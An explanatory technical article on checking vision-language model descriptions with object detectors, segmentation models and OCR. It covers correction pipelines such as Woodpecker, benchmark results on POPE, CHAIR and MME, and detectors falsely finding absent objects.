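# Object detectors, text readers and segmentation models as checkers of what AI says about images

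## What does it mean to check a claim about an image with a vision tool?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and describe scenes to people who cannot see them. The answers read well but sometimes mention things that are not there. A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not support. The problem is older than chat assistants. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, include a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. A captioning model of the time described her as being on a bench, but the photograph contains no bench. An invented bench does little harm, but Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language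 Models*, give the example of a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to tell apart two medicines that look alike.

One way to catch such errors is to split the response into statements and pass each one to a program with a narrower visual task, such as finding named objects or reading text. The verifier is the tool or model that decides whether the image supports a statement.

### From a description to claims

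Suppose a VLM describes a street photograph this way: "Two men are sitting on a green bench outside a shop. The sign above the door reads OPEN, and a dog is asleep to the left of the bench." A claim is one checkable statement taken from a response. These two sentences contain about fourteen claims, and six of these are only claims that some object exists.

Four kinds of verifier could test a claim about an image. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and any object name or phrase and returns boxes, each with a score for how well it matches. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to a named object or surface. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the text in an image. A model judge is a vision-language model (VLM) that receives the image and a claim and is asked whether the claim is true.

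| Claim | Kind | Possible verifier | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Object | Detector | Boxes around candidate dogs, each with a score |
| There are two men | Count | Detector or segmentation model | One box or mask per man, which a program then counts |
| The bench is green | Colour | Detector with the query "green bench", or model judge | Boxes with scores, or yes/no |
| The sign reads OPEN | Text | OCR | A string of characters and its place in the image |
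| The dog is to the left of the bench | Position | Detector plus arithmetic on coordinates | Two boxes to compare |
| The dog is asleep | Action | Model judge | Yes/no |

The other claims depend on the object claims. If there is no dog, there is no need to check whether it lies to the left of the bench. A detector can help check position indirectly, since a program can compare the horizontal centres of two boxes, though this works better for "left of" than for "outside a shop". A program usually can't check an action from the boxes, because a sleeping dog can fill the same box as one that is lying awake.

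UniHD, the checker presented in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), divides the work similarly. A VLM (GPT-4V or Gemini) splits the response into claims and writes a query for each suitable tool. In the paper's example, a claim about an athlete's uniform produced the object query "athlete, uniform", and the detector Grounding DINO returned the coordinates of two boxes for each object. The same claim produced a question about the uniform's colour, which went back to the VLM. UniHD treats positions, colours and actions as attributes and sends questions about all of them to the VLM. A text reader handles writing in the scene, and a web search handles claims about outside facts. The VLM, rather than the tools, then judges the claims using the image and the collected evidence, and gives its reasons.

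Splitting the response can itself fail. Ren and colleagues, who check only claims about objects, do it by looking up words in a fixed list of categories and synonyms instead of using a language model. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but objects missing from the list are never checked.

### How an open-vocabulary detector works

Older detectors could find only the categories they were trained on, such as the 80 everyday objects labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs. Their last layer holds one learned row of numbers per category. Open-vocabulary detectors replace those rows with numbers computed from words.

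Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, the paper behind the detector GLIP, set the change out in two formulas. A classical detector computes

S = O Wᵀ

where O has one row of numbers (a feature vector) for each region of the image and W has one learned row for each category. GLIP computes

S = O Pᵀ

where P has one row for each word, or piece of a word, in a text prompt. Each entry of S is a dot product: multiply the region's numbers by the word's numbers, place by place, and add up the results. A high value means a good match. For a phrase such as "traffic light", GLIP averages the probabilities of the pieces. Training raises the scores of regions and words that belong together and lowers the others. Because the rows of P come from a language encoder, a user can type in a name for which nobody drew a training box, and the detector will still produce a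 score.

Detectors differ in when they combine the query with the image. A late-interaction detector processes the two with separate encoders and compares the results only at the end. OWL-ViT, which Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, works this way. Its image encoder divides the image into square patches (576 for a 768-by-768-pixel image with patches 32 pixels wide) and produces one candidate box and one vector for each patch. Its text encoder turns each query into a vector without access to the image. The detector then compares every candidate with every query. A verifier can therefore encode a photograph once and score every object name in a long response against it. Minderer and colleagues ran 1,203 category names on each test image.

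YOLO-World, from Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, goes further in the direction of speed. The user encodes a vocabulary in advance and stores it, and the detector matches it to each new image at about 52 images per second on one graphics card. The score for box k and query j is

s = α · cos(eₖ, wⱼ) + β

where cos measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and α and β are learned constants that stretch and shift the result. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, whose work on detector errors comes up below, class YOLO-World as late interaction. That is a simplification, because its middle layers do mix text vectors into the image features before the final comparison. It does share one limit with OWL-ViT: a whole query shrinks to a single vector. *Ref-YOLO-World*, a 2026 successor, starts from this weakness. As *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) explains, one vector per expression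 leaves no way to match the separate words for an attribute, a location or a relation to the image. "The man to the left of the green bench" becomes one point in space, and the "left" in it may count for very little.

Early fusion mixes the two inputs before the detector settles on any boxes. The mechanism is cross-attention, in which each image vector absorbs a weighted blend of the word vectors, and each word vector a weighted blend of the image vectors. GLIP does this in its last encoding layers. Grounding DINO, from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding DINO*, does it at three stages:

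1. A "feature enhancer" runs cross-attention in both directions between the image features and the text features.
2. From the image features, usually more than 10,000 of them, the detector keeps the 900 whose best match with any word in the prompt is highest. These become the candidates.
3. A decoder refines the 900 candidates over six layers, and each layer consults both the image and the text again.

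Finally, the detector scores each candidate against each word by dot product and returns boxes paired with phrases. The words in a prompt also attend to each other, so category names in a list can interfere with one another. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues block attention between unrelated names but keep it within each phrase.

Fusion makes detection slower. Minderer and colleagues rejected it for OWL-ViT because each new combination of image and query needs another pass through the whole image model. Its advantage is that it handles phrases that single out one object among several by its properties, such as "the green bench", more accurately. However, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, found that early-fusion detectors are far more prone than late-interaction ones to detecting objects that are absent. When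 they queried Grounding DINO for a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever, it returned a high-confidence box around the dog. This is a serious drawback in a verifier, because checking for hallucinations constantly involves querying for absent objects.

### Segmentation models, text readers and model judges

A segmentation model answers a query with masks, that is, with the exact pixels, where a detector gives rectangles. This suits surfaces such as grass or sky, which fit badly into a box. The current reference point is Meta's SAM 3, which takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. Its scoring deserves a closer look. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, argue that deciding whether a thing is in the picture needs the whole scene, while deciding where it is needs local detail, and that one candidate box does both jobs poorly. They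 therefore added a separate component, the presence token, that estimates only the probability that the named thing appears anywhere. The final score of a candidate is

p(the thing is present) × p(this candidate matches, given that the thing is present)

If the presence estimate for "dog" is 0.05, no candidate can score above 0.05, however much it looks like a dog. This is closer to what a verifier needs than a plain matching score. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, such as "striped cat", and Carion and colleagues pair it with a VLM for longer descriptions. Some short phrases are also ambiguous, such as "mouse", which can mean the animal or the device.

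OCR works as a pipeline. PP-OCRv5, described in the *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), cleans up the image, finds the regions that contain text, checks which way up each line runs, and then recognises the characters. To test the claim that a sign reads OPEN, a program compares the recognised string with the claimed one, and someone has to decide beforehand whether "Open" or "OPEN 9–5" counts as a match. Text readers are small models, and *PP-OCRv6* (2026), from Baidu's PaddlePaddle team, reports a family of them with 1.5 to 34.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whose medium version beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at recognising text on Baidu's own benchmark.

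A model judge needs no special query. It can check any claim in the table above, including the sleeping dog, and explain its answer. The VLM that wrote the response is the simplest judge to set up, but its biases are a good reason to use another checker. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that VLMs tend to add objects that are common in their training images or that usually accompany something in the scene. For four models, on average 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent COCO objects. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older captioners. In one example, a captioner hallucinated a fork next to a plate of broccoli. A model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first, while a model that used only the image did not have it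 among its top guesses.

Asking the same VLM a second time leaves that expectation in place. Ren and colleagues argue more generally that adjustments inside the system that produced an error may preserve the bias behind it, and that high internal confidence does not establish that an object is there. A detector does not produce its answer by continuing a sentence. It also returns a location, so a person can look at the box and see what triggered the detection.

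The separation between the model and its checker is only partial, though. LLaVA, one of three VLMs that Ren and colleagues tested, processes images with an encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Some versions of OWL-ViT, the detector they used to check it, also start from CLIP. If CLIP confuses two things, LLaVA and the detector could make the same mistake.

### From a score to a verdict

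A detector returns a list of boxes with scores, but checking a claim requires a yes or no. The usual rule is to count the object as found if the highest score is above a threshold. Say the query "dog" returns boxes with scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.09, and the threshold is 0.35. The claim that the image contains a dog passes because the first box is above the threshold. The threshold also determines how many dogs are counted, since only boxes above it are included. Here the count is one, but lowering the threshold to 0.20 would make it two.

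A verifier can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, it passes a claim about something that is not in the image, as when a folded coat scores 0.40 for "dog". In a false rejection, it rejects a claim about something that is there, as when a dog half hidden by the bench scores only 0.30. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so a detector's accuracy at a single threshold is hard to interpret. Ruis and colleagues therefore raise the threshold until false detections on images without the object fall to a chosen rate, then measure how well the detector still finds objects that are present.

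Ren and colleagues warn against reading a detector's score of 0.58 as a 58% chance that there is a dog, because developers build these scores to rank candidates and the number shifts with the wording of the query. The scores for "dog" and "a photo of a dog" can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the team averages the top scores from four phrasings and also checks whether the boxes fall in the same place.

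A detector can mark a dog with a box, but it can't directly show that an image contains no dog. The checker has to infer that from the lack of a good box, which can also happen when the object is small, seen from an unusual angle or described by a rare word.

### POPE and CHAIR

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Both concern objects only, and both usually take their answers from the COCO labels.

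POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced, consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It comes in three variants, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any labelled category that does not appear in the photograph.
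- **Popular:** the categories most frequent in the whole dataset that this photograph lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the absent categories that most often occur together with the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop.

Half the right answers in POPE are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 50%. Some early VLMs almost always did. On the random variant, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time and scored 53%. The questions can also test verifiers. Ruis and colleagues used them to test detectors, with each object name as a query.

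Many newer VLMs get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right, so label quality has become a real limit. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 images by hand in *RePOPE*. Of the questions marked "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, and 1.7% of those marked "no" were wrong. A typical false "yes" was a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and a typical false "no" was a person the annotators had missed in the background. A small difference between two verifiers on the original POPE may therefore be due only to the labels.

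CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues, scores free descriptions instead of yes/no answers. It has two forms:

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention at least one absent object ÷ all captions

CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects ÷ all mentions of objects

Lower CHAIR scores are better. The caption about the woman on the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench, one of which is absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. A program finds the mentions by mapping words to the 80 COCO categories through a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person"). It does not count a hot dog as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the photograph's COCO object labels or its human-written captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of the two sources inflated the hallucination rate.

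CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in length and its CHAIRₛ rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. This can also make a verifier look better than it is, because deleting phrases from a caption lowers the score even if the phrases are poorly chosen. To control for this, Ren and colleagues compare their method with random deletion of objects and track how many of the real objects the edited captions still mention.

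## How can a detector be used to correct a response after it is written?

In correction after generation, the VLM writes its response as usual, tools check it, and a language model rewrites the parts that the tools contradict. The best-known system of this kind is *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), and most later ones borrow from it or are compared with it. The VLM does not need retraining, and because Woodpecker uses only the image and the text, it can also correct a VLM whose inner workings are secret.

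### One sentence through Woodpecker's five stages

In one example from the paper, a VLM described a photograph of an elephant walking on a dirt ground "with a blue bag and a tire nearby", but the photograph shows two tires. The paper shows the sentence only before and after correction, but the prompts and templates largely determine the steps in between.

1. Concept extraction. GPT-3.5-turbo, a text-only language model from OpenAI, lists the objects in the sentence as general categories: elephant, bag, tire.
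2. Question formulation. A template asks of each object whether the image contains any and how many. GPT-3.5-turbo adds questions about attributes, such as what colour the bag is or what the elephant is doing.
3. Validation. Grounding DINO answers the questions about existence and number by searching for each object name and counting the boxes. BLIP-2, an older VLM that gives short answers, handles the attributes. Yin and colleagues preferred it to chat-style VLMs because it hallucinates less.
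4. Claim generation. A template turns the detector's results into statements about the image, such as "There are 2 tires" or "There is no dog". A small language model merges each attribute question with its answer, for example into "The bag is blue".
5. Correction. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the original sentence and these statements. Its instructions are to make the numbers match, to change as little as possible, and to add a box after each object.

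The rewritten response mentions two tires and gives a box for each. The second tire is at the bottom of the picture, against the left edge, where the VLM could easily have missed it. A reader who doubts the correction can look there. The response also now opens with "In this snapshot", a change that was not based on the evidence.

The language model that makes the correction never receives the image. Its only evidence about the image comes from Grounding DINO and BLIP-2, so the correction can be only as accurate as their answers.

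### What Woodpecker achieved on POPE

Yin and colleagues tested four VLMs from 2023 on a small version of POPE, with 50 images and six questions per image in each variant. Because a bare "yes" gives the pipeline little information, a program first combined the question and answer into a sentence such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image." The table shows the random variant. Recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes".

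| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.00% | 87.67% | 84.00% | 78.67% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% | 85.33% | 34.67% | 77.33% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% | 86.33% | 94.67% | 78.00% |
| Otter | 72.33% | 86.67% | 91.33% | 78.67% |

MiniGPT-4 gained more than 30 points and LLaVA fewer than two, yet all four models ended within about 2.5 points of each other. Their recall also converged, rising for MiniGPT-4 and falling for the other three. This suggests that the detector determines the result after correction. If the corrector follows Grounding DINO, the VLM's first answer hardly matters, and the "after" columns mostly measure how well Grounding DINO does on POPE.

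*RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) supports this reading with a rebuild that kept Grounding DINO and the small model that merges questions and answers, but replaced the other models with GPT-5.4-mini. The rebuild was used to correct an early LLaVA that answered "yes" to 98.2% of the present objects. Correction lowered its recall to 79.2%, almost the same as in 2023, although the language models were three years newer.

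The table shows that Woodpecker reduced LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers about absent objects from 18 to 5, but also reduced its correct answers about present objects from 126 to 118 out of 150. The net gain was five correct answers in 300 questions. Correction helps more where the VLM makes more errors. On the adversarial variant, it removed 33 of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers and wrongly denied 11 more real objects, raising accuracy from 73.33% to 80.67%.

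### What it achieved on MME

MME is a broader benchmark of yes/no questions than POPE, and Yin and colleagues used the four parts that bear on hallucination: existence, count, position and colour. Each part has 30 images with two questions per image, one with the right answer "yes" and one with "no". The score for a part is

score = 100 × (share of questions right + share of images with both questions right)

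The maximum is 200 for each part and 800 in all. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right but never both questions about an image, so it scores 50.

| Model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 53 → 55 | 78 → 155 | 422 → 565 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100 → 183 | 62 → 163 | 53 → 60 | 65 → 122 | 280 → 528 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 102 → 200 | 73 → 132 | 58 → 78 | 67 → 145 | 300 → 555 |
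| Otter | 185 → 195 | 95 → 160 | 50 → 52 | 118 → 165 | 448 → 572 |

The gains are large in count, between 58 and 102 points, and nearly as large in colour. Position scores hardly change except for mPLUG-Owl, and three of the four models remain close to the score for always answering "yes". Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and that GPT-3.5-turbo cannot work them out from box coordinates.

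To measure what each tool contributed, they replaced the VLM with a dummy that answers "yes" to everything, so any correct "no" had to come from the tools. They gave the corrector evidence from the detector, from BLIP-2, or from both. The detector produced most of the gain on questions about existence and count, and BLIP-2 produced the gain on questions about colour.

With both tools, 79.2% of the answers were right after correction, against 50% for the dummy. The 79.2% includes right answers that the corrector kept as well as wrong ones that it fixed. The rest are wrong answers that it left unchanged and right answers that it made wrong. Because the dummy never answers "no", this test can't show whether the pipeline corrects a VLM that wrongly says an object is absent.

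### What happens to free descriptions

Yes/no questions suit a detector because they already name the object to search for. For free descriptions, Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4V to rate responses out of ten before and after correction. Accuracy ratings rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points for all four models, and detail ratings rose for three. This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and only the corrected responses contained boxes. GPT-4V could use the boxes to identify the corrected version, and it could also count them as detail. In the elephant example, it gave them as its reason for a higher detail score.

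*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) re-tested Woodpecker on captions using CHAIR, a measure that needs no judge. For LLaVA-1.5, a stronger successor of LLaVA, correction lowered CHAIRₛ from 50.0% to 45.8% and CHAIRᵢ from 15.4% to 14.8%. For LLaVA-MORE, a newer relative, CHAIRₛ fell only from 52.0% to 51.0%. On the AMBER benchmark, coverage, the share of an image's objects that a description mentions, fell by about two points for both models, so Woodpecker had removed mentions of some real objects along with the invented ones.

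### What correction costs

The first drawback is that correction is slow. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) counts three to five model calls per response for pipelines of this type, and each call has to wait for the one before. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed their own version of Woodpecker at 245.9 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 38.5 seconds for the VLM alone. Their version made four calls to the VLM and one to Grounding DINO for every object mentioned.

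Errors in one stage also carry over into later ones. Suppose Grounding DINO misses both of the elephant's tires. Stage four then produces "There is no tire", stage five deletes the tire from the sentence, and no later step checks the image. Wu and colleagues add that a single round of rewriting often can't fix a poor first response.

Woodpecker can also miss errors at the start, when it chooses what to check. Its first prompt asks only for objects that the sentence mentions "in a certain tone", and its second rules out questions about anything marked "maybe" or "likely". If a VLM writes that there may be a dog behind the fence, Woodpecker will probably not check for the dog at all. It also cannot notice an important object that the VLM left out, because its queries come from the response.

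Finally, the corrector may not use the evidence it receives. RelCheck extends Woodpecker with evidence about positions, and Patil and colleagues compared it with their rebuild of Woodpecker on 240 MME questions. The rebuild beat RelCheck on eight position questions. Each time, RelCheck's evidence gave the right position, but the corrector, GPT-5.4, did not apply it because other evidence contradicted it. A better language model did not help by itself. When Patil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, the same evidence as the rebuild, the MME total was 580, against 585 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

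### What later systems changed

Some later systems use more evidence. RelCheck, for example, finds relations between objects in two ways. It compares the centres of the detector's boxes, ignoring left-right gaps below 8% of the image width, and it runs RelTR, a model that takes an image and returns triples such as (cat, wearing, hat), each with a confidence score. Together these raised the MME position score from 103.3 in the rebuild to 135.0. The count score stayed at 146.7, as expected, because both systems count with the same detector.

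Some methods restrict the edits a corrector can make. RelCheck discards any rewrite that changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters and returns the original response. *HaloProbe* (2026) marks the objects it classifies as invented and has a language model delete only those. The language model can make small grammar repairs but cannot add new objects.

*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM 3 to find the objects named in a claim and collects masks, boxes and enlarged crops. It turns these into short written statements, and a VLM then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The answer changes only if the VLM cites specific evidence and its confidence exceeds a threshold between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. Otherwise Kestrel keeps the answer and gathers more evidence, for up to three rounds. Like the agreement checks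 of Ren and colleagues, these restrictions are meant to keep one bad detection from deleting a real object.

Zhao and colleagues changed the order of work. They argue that a model which rereads the image with the response in front of it tends to find what the response mentions. Their system, TIGER, therefore has the VLM list facts from the image before any response exists, and then separately list the claims in the response. Each claim gets a risk

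r = (1 − s) + λ·c

where s measures how well the claim matches the facts from the image, c measures how strongly one of those facts contradicts it, and λ sets the weight of contradiction. In each of up to five rounds, the VLM re-examines the riskiest fifth of the claims.

Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on 1,000 photographs that lacked an expected object, such as a beach without an umbrella. Feedback written with the response in view mentioned the missing object in 5.0% of cases, while TIGER's feedback mentioned it in 2.0%. When they used Grounding DINO instead of the VLM to produce the list of facts, the share of captions with an invented object rose only slightly, from 5.0% to 5.5%. The captions also matched human-written captions of the same images less closely, because a list of detected objects contains no attributes or relations.

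The detector itself is optional in this design. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model splits the caption into claims, and a VLM receives the image and the question "True or False?" for each one. The program reads the probabilities of the two answers and computes

h = −log(max(p(true) − p(false), ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. A claim with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets h = 0.22, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets 2.3. Claims below a threshold count as facts, and a language model rewrites the caption from the two lists. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) had used the same prompts for splitting and rewriting.

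The rewriting itself now takes little compute. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) tested several language models on captions with the suspect words marked. Two small ones, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, needed about 0.3 seconds, and leaving out the image made little difference to the CHAIR score. The gains depended on marking the right words.

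### Correcting while the model writes

Two systems correct the response while generating it, so that an invented object cannot influence later sentences. Wu and colleagues trained VLMs on 1.3 million examples to mark each phrase as confident or unconfident. When the probability of the "unconfident" marker passes a threshold, the model goes back to the last confident phrase and generates again from there. On LLaVA-1.5 this lowered CHAIRₛ from 50.0% to 37.0%, with slightly better coverage. A stricter threshold lowered CHAIRₛ to 13.6%, but coverage fell from 51.0% to 26.9%.

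Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, detect invented objects from a VLM's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word or image patch contributes to the next word. The method doesn't require further training of the VLM. For LLaVA-1.5, a simple classifier uses 2,051 attention values for each object mention to estimate the risk that the object is invented. If the risk is too high, the program returns to the point just before the mention, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the VLM continue. A random invented mention received a higher risk than a random real one about 93% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% when the VLM's confidence in its words was used instead. At the main setting, the method reduced CHAIRₛ by 30.4% relative to its original value without shortening the captions, and generation used 1.61 times the normal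 computing resources.

Both methods need far less compute than Woodpecker, but neither is independent of the VLM, as Woodpecker is. The verifier needs access to signals inside the VLM, and it produces no bounding box for a person to inspect.

### Does correction still help newer models?

The VLMs that Woodpecker first corrected made so many mistakes that a moderately accurate detector greatly improved their responses. Mao et al. and Zhao et al. have since run versions of Woodpecker on newer models. Higher scores are better on POPE and MME, and lower scores are better on CHAIRₛ.

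| VLM | Test | Alone | With Woodpecker | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | POPE accuracy, COCO average | 87.4% | 88.4% | Mao and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5 8B | POPE accuracy, COCO average | 88.2% | 89.3% | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MME total | 731.7 | 731.7 | Mao and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5 8B | MME total | 743.3 | 715.0 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | CHAIRₛ | 7.0% | 10.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
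| GPT-5.5 | CHAIRₛ | 12.0% | 8.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | CHAIRₛ | 3.0% | 1.1% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CHAIRₛ | 8.0% | 6.0% | Zhao and colleagues |

On POPE the gain has shrunk to about one point, much less than the share of wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in that benchmark. On MME one model gained nothing, and the other's overall score fell, with losses on count, position and colour.

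A strong VLM has less to gain because it invents fewer objects. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of invented objects and 20% of real ones, roughly what the rebuild by Patil and colleagues did on POPE. If 15 of 100 mentioned objects are invented, it removes about 13 of them and 17 real ones. If only three are invented, it removes nearly all three and 19 real ones. It would probably remove fewer real objects in practice, since the objects that a VLM mentions unprompted tend to be easy to see, but the trade-off still gets worse as the VLM invents fewer objects.

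The caption results look better, at least for the three commercial models. CHAIR does not penalise captions for losing real objects, but the rewritten captions were at least as close to the human-written ones as before. The version that Zhao and colleagues ran also differs from the original. It has no BLIP-2, the VLM under test does all the language work, and when Grounding DINO finds nothing, the program skips the object instead of recording its absence. The corrector must then work out from a missing statement that it should delete the object. GPT-5.5 may do this better than a model with 7 billion parameters, which would explain why Qwen2.5-Omni got worse. Qwen2.5-Omni's CHAIRᵢ barely changed (6.9% to 6.7%), so its rewritten captions probably mention more objects, including more invented ones.

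*Self-Correction Inside the Model* (Fu, 2026) reports a related problem with methods that target particular habits of older VLMs, such as relying on language instead of the image. These methods work much less well on stronger VLMs, which show the habits less consistently. Correction with a detector does not rely on these habits, but it still requires the VLM to make more mistakes than the detector.

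Kestrel shows that correction can still help if the evidence is good. It raised Qwen3-VL from 87.37% to 89.45% on POPE and from 731.7 to 760.0 on MME. It also raised InternVL3.5's MME score by 20 points, whereas Woodpecker had lowered it by 28. However, Kestrel takes 18.75 seconds per question instead of 0.78. When Mao and colleagues removed SAM 3, POPE accuracy fell back to 87.58%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the external tool. Removing the rule that only strong evidence may change an answer lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points.

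## How far can a detector be trusted to say that an object is present or absent?

A detector used as a verifier must find the dog in a photograph of a dog and report no dog in a photograph without one. Developers mostly test detectors on the first task.

### Boxes around objects that are not there

The usual measure of a detector is average precision (AP). A program sorts all the detector's boxes for a category by score and goes down the list. At each step it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of the real objects that those boxes have found. AP is the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1. A box is right if it overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5. A perfect detector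 has an AP of 1, which some papers write as 100.

AP is a poor measure of how a detector behaves when the object is missing, because the images in standard test sets nearly always contain at least one of the queried categories. Ruis and colleagues built a stricter test from LVIS, a dataset that labels 1,203 kinds of object and lists some categories confirmed to be absent from each photograph. They queried one category at a time, so any box for a confirmed-absent category was a false positive. They set the detector's threshold to allow a fixed number of false boxes per absent-object query, then computed AP on the categories that were present.

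| Detector | Type | AP, no limit | AP at 0.05 false boxes per query | AP at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.464 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.274 |

Grounding DINO loses more than 90% of its AP at the strictest setting, while OV-DINO loses about a fifth. LLMDet, a newer early-fusion detector, has the best ordinary AP in the table but does hardly better than Grounding DINO when false boxes are counted. At a threshold of 0.25, a larger version of LLMDet drew an average of 2.4 false boxes for each absent object.

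Ruis and colleagues trace false detections of absent objects to the cross-attention between image and prompt. The weights that an image patch gives to the words always add up to 1, so every patch must take in some information from the prompt, even when no word matches it. If the prompt is "tractor", the patches that show a golden retriever absorb some "tractor" information, and the last layers of the detector then find tractor features inside a well-defined object. The detector can still tell a dog from a tractor, since the false tractor usually disappeared when the team added the name of something in the picture, such as "grass", to the prompt. Adding a second absent name did not help, and the detector assigned the box to one of the two absent names.

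This flaw did not appear in training because every training image contained at least one of the named categories, so the detector only had to give irrelevant words less weight than a relevant one. Late-interaction detectors avoid the problem because their final comparisons can all score low at once.

The category name seems to matter little, since common and rare categories both produced about 2.3 false boxes per query. Images with more medium-sized and large objects produced more false boxes (a correlation of 0.34). The detector apparently draws boxes around any prominent objects and gives them the only name available. A verifier is therefore most likely to make this error in busy scenes.

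Tests on POPE partly hide this weakness. When limited to 0.01 false boxes per query on POPE's questions, Grounding DINO kept 0.293 of its 0.546 AP. Its training data included COCO, the source of POPE's photographs and categories. On LVIS, which uses the same photographs with other categories, its performance collapsed. Woodpecker's POPE scores therefore probably overstate its detector's reliability, and the detector would be a less reliable check on a VLM that invents a parakeet or a stepladder than on one that invents a chair.

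### Giving the detector a "none of the above"

Ruis and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They add a few neutral tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and treat them as extra category names. Attention from patches with no matching word can then go to a sink, and the program discards any box whose best match is a sink.

The best kind of sink varies by detector. The original Grounding DINO works best with random vectors, GLIP with the average of all word vectors in the vocabulary, and LLMDet with a short string of brackets. Sixty-four images are enough to choose the best kind. For the small LLMDet, most of the gain came from the first eight sinks, and 24 worked best.

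At 0.01 false boxes per query, sinks raised the AP of the small LLMDet from 0.045 to 0.223. They raised the AP of Grounding DINO, the detector in Woodpecker, only from 0.037 to 0.073. With no limit on false boxes, Grounding DINO's AP fell from 0.396 to 0.359 because some weak but correct boxes dropped below the threshold. Late-interaction detectors were still better at the strictest setting. Almost all the absurd errors disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were near misses, such as a Labrador detected as a cocker spaniel or an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern.

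Training a detector on queries for absent objects doesn't reliably prevent false detections, because there are too many possible pairs of image and absent object to cover by example. Grounding DINO's closed successors were trained on many more of these queries, but Ruis and colleagues still got confident false detections from them, including a red panda detected as Jenga blocks.

SAM 3 has gone furthest in this direction. Carion and colleagues trained it on hard negatives, which are phrases naming things absent from the image for which an earlier version of the model had still drawn masks. Adding more hard negatives improved every measure, especially the decision whether the thing is present. A separate AI verifier improved that decision further. The verifier normally checks whether a set of masks covers every instance of a phrase. If it returns "incomplete" when given no masks, it judges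 the thing to be present, so its answer can replace SAM 3's presence score.

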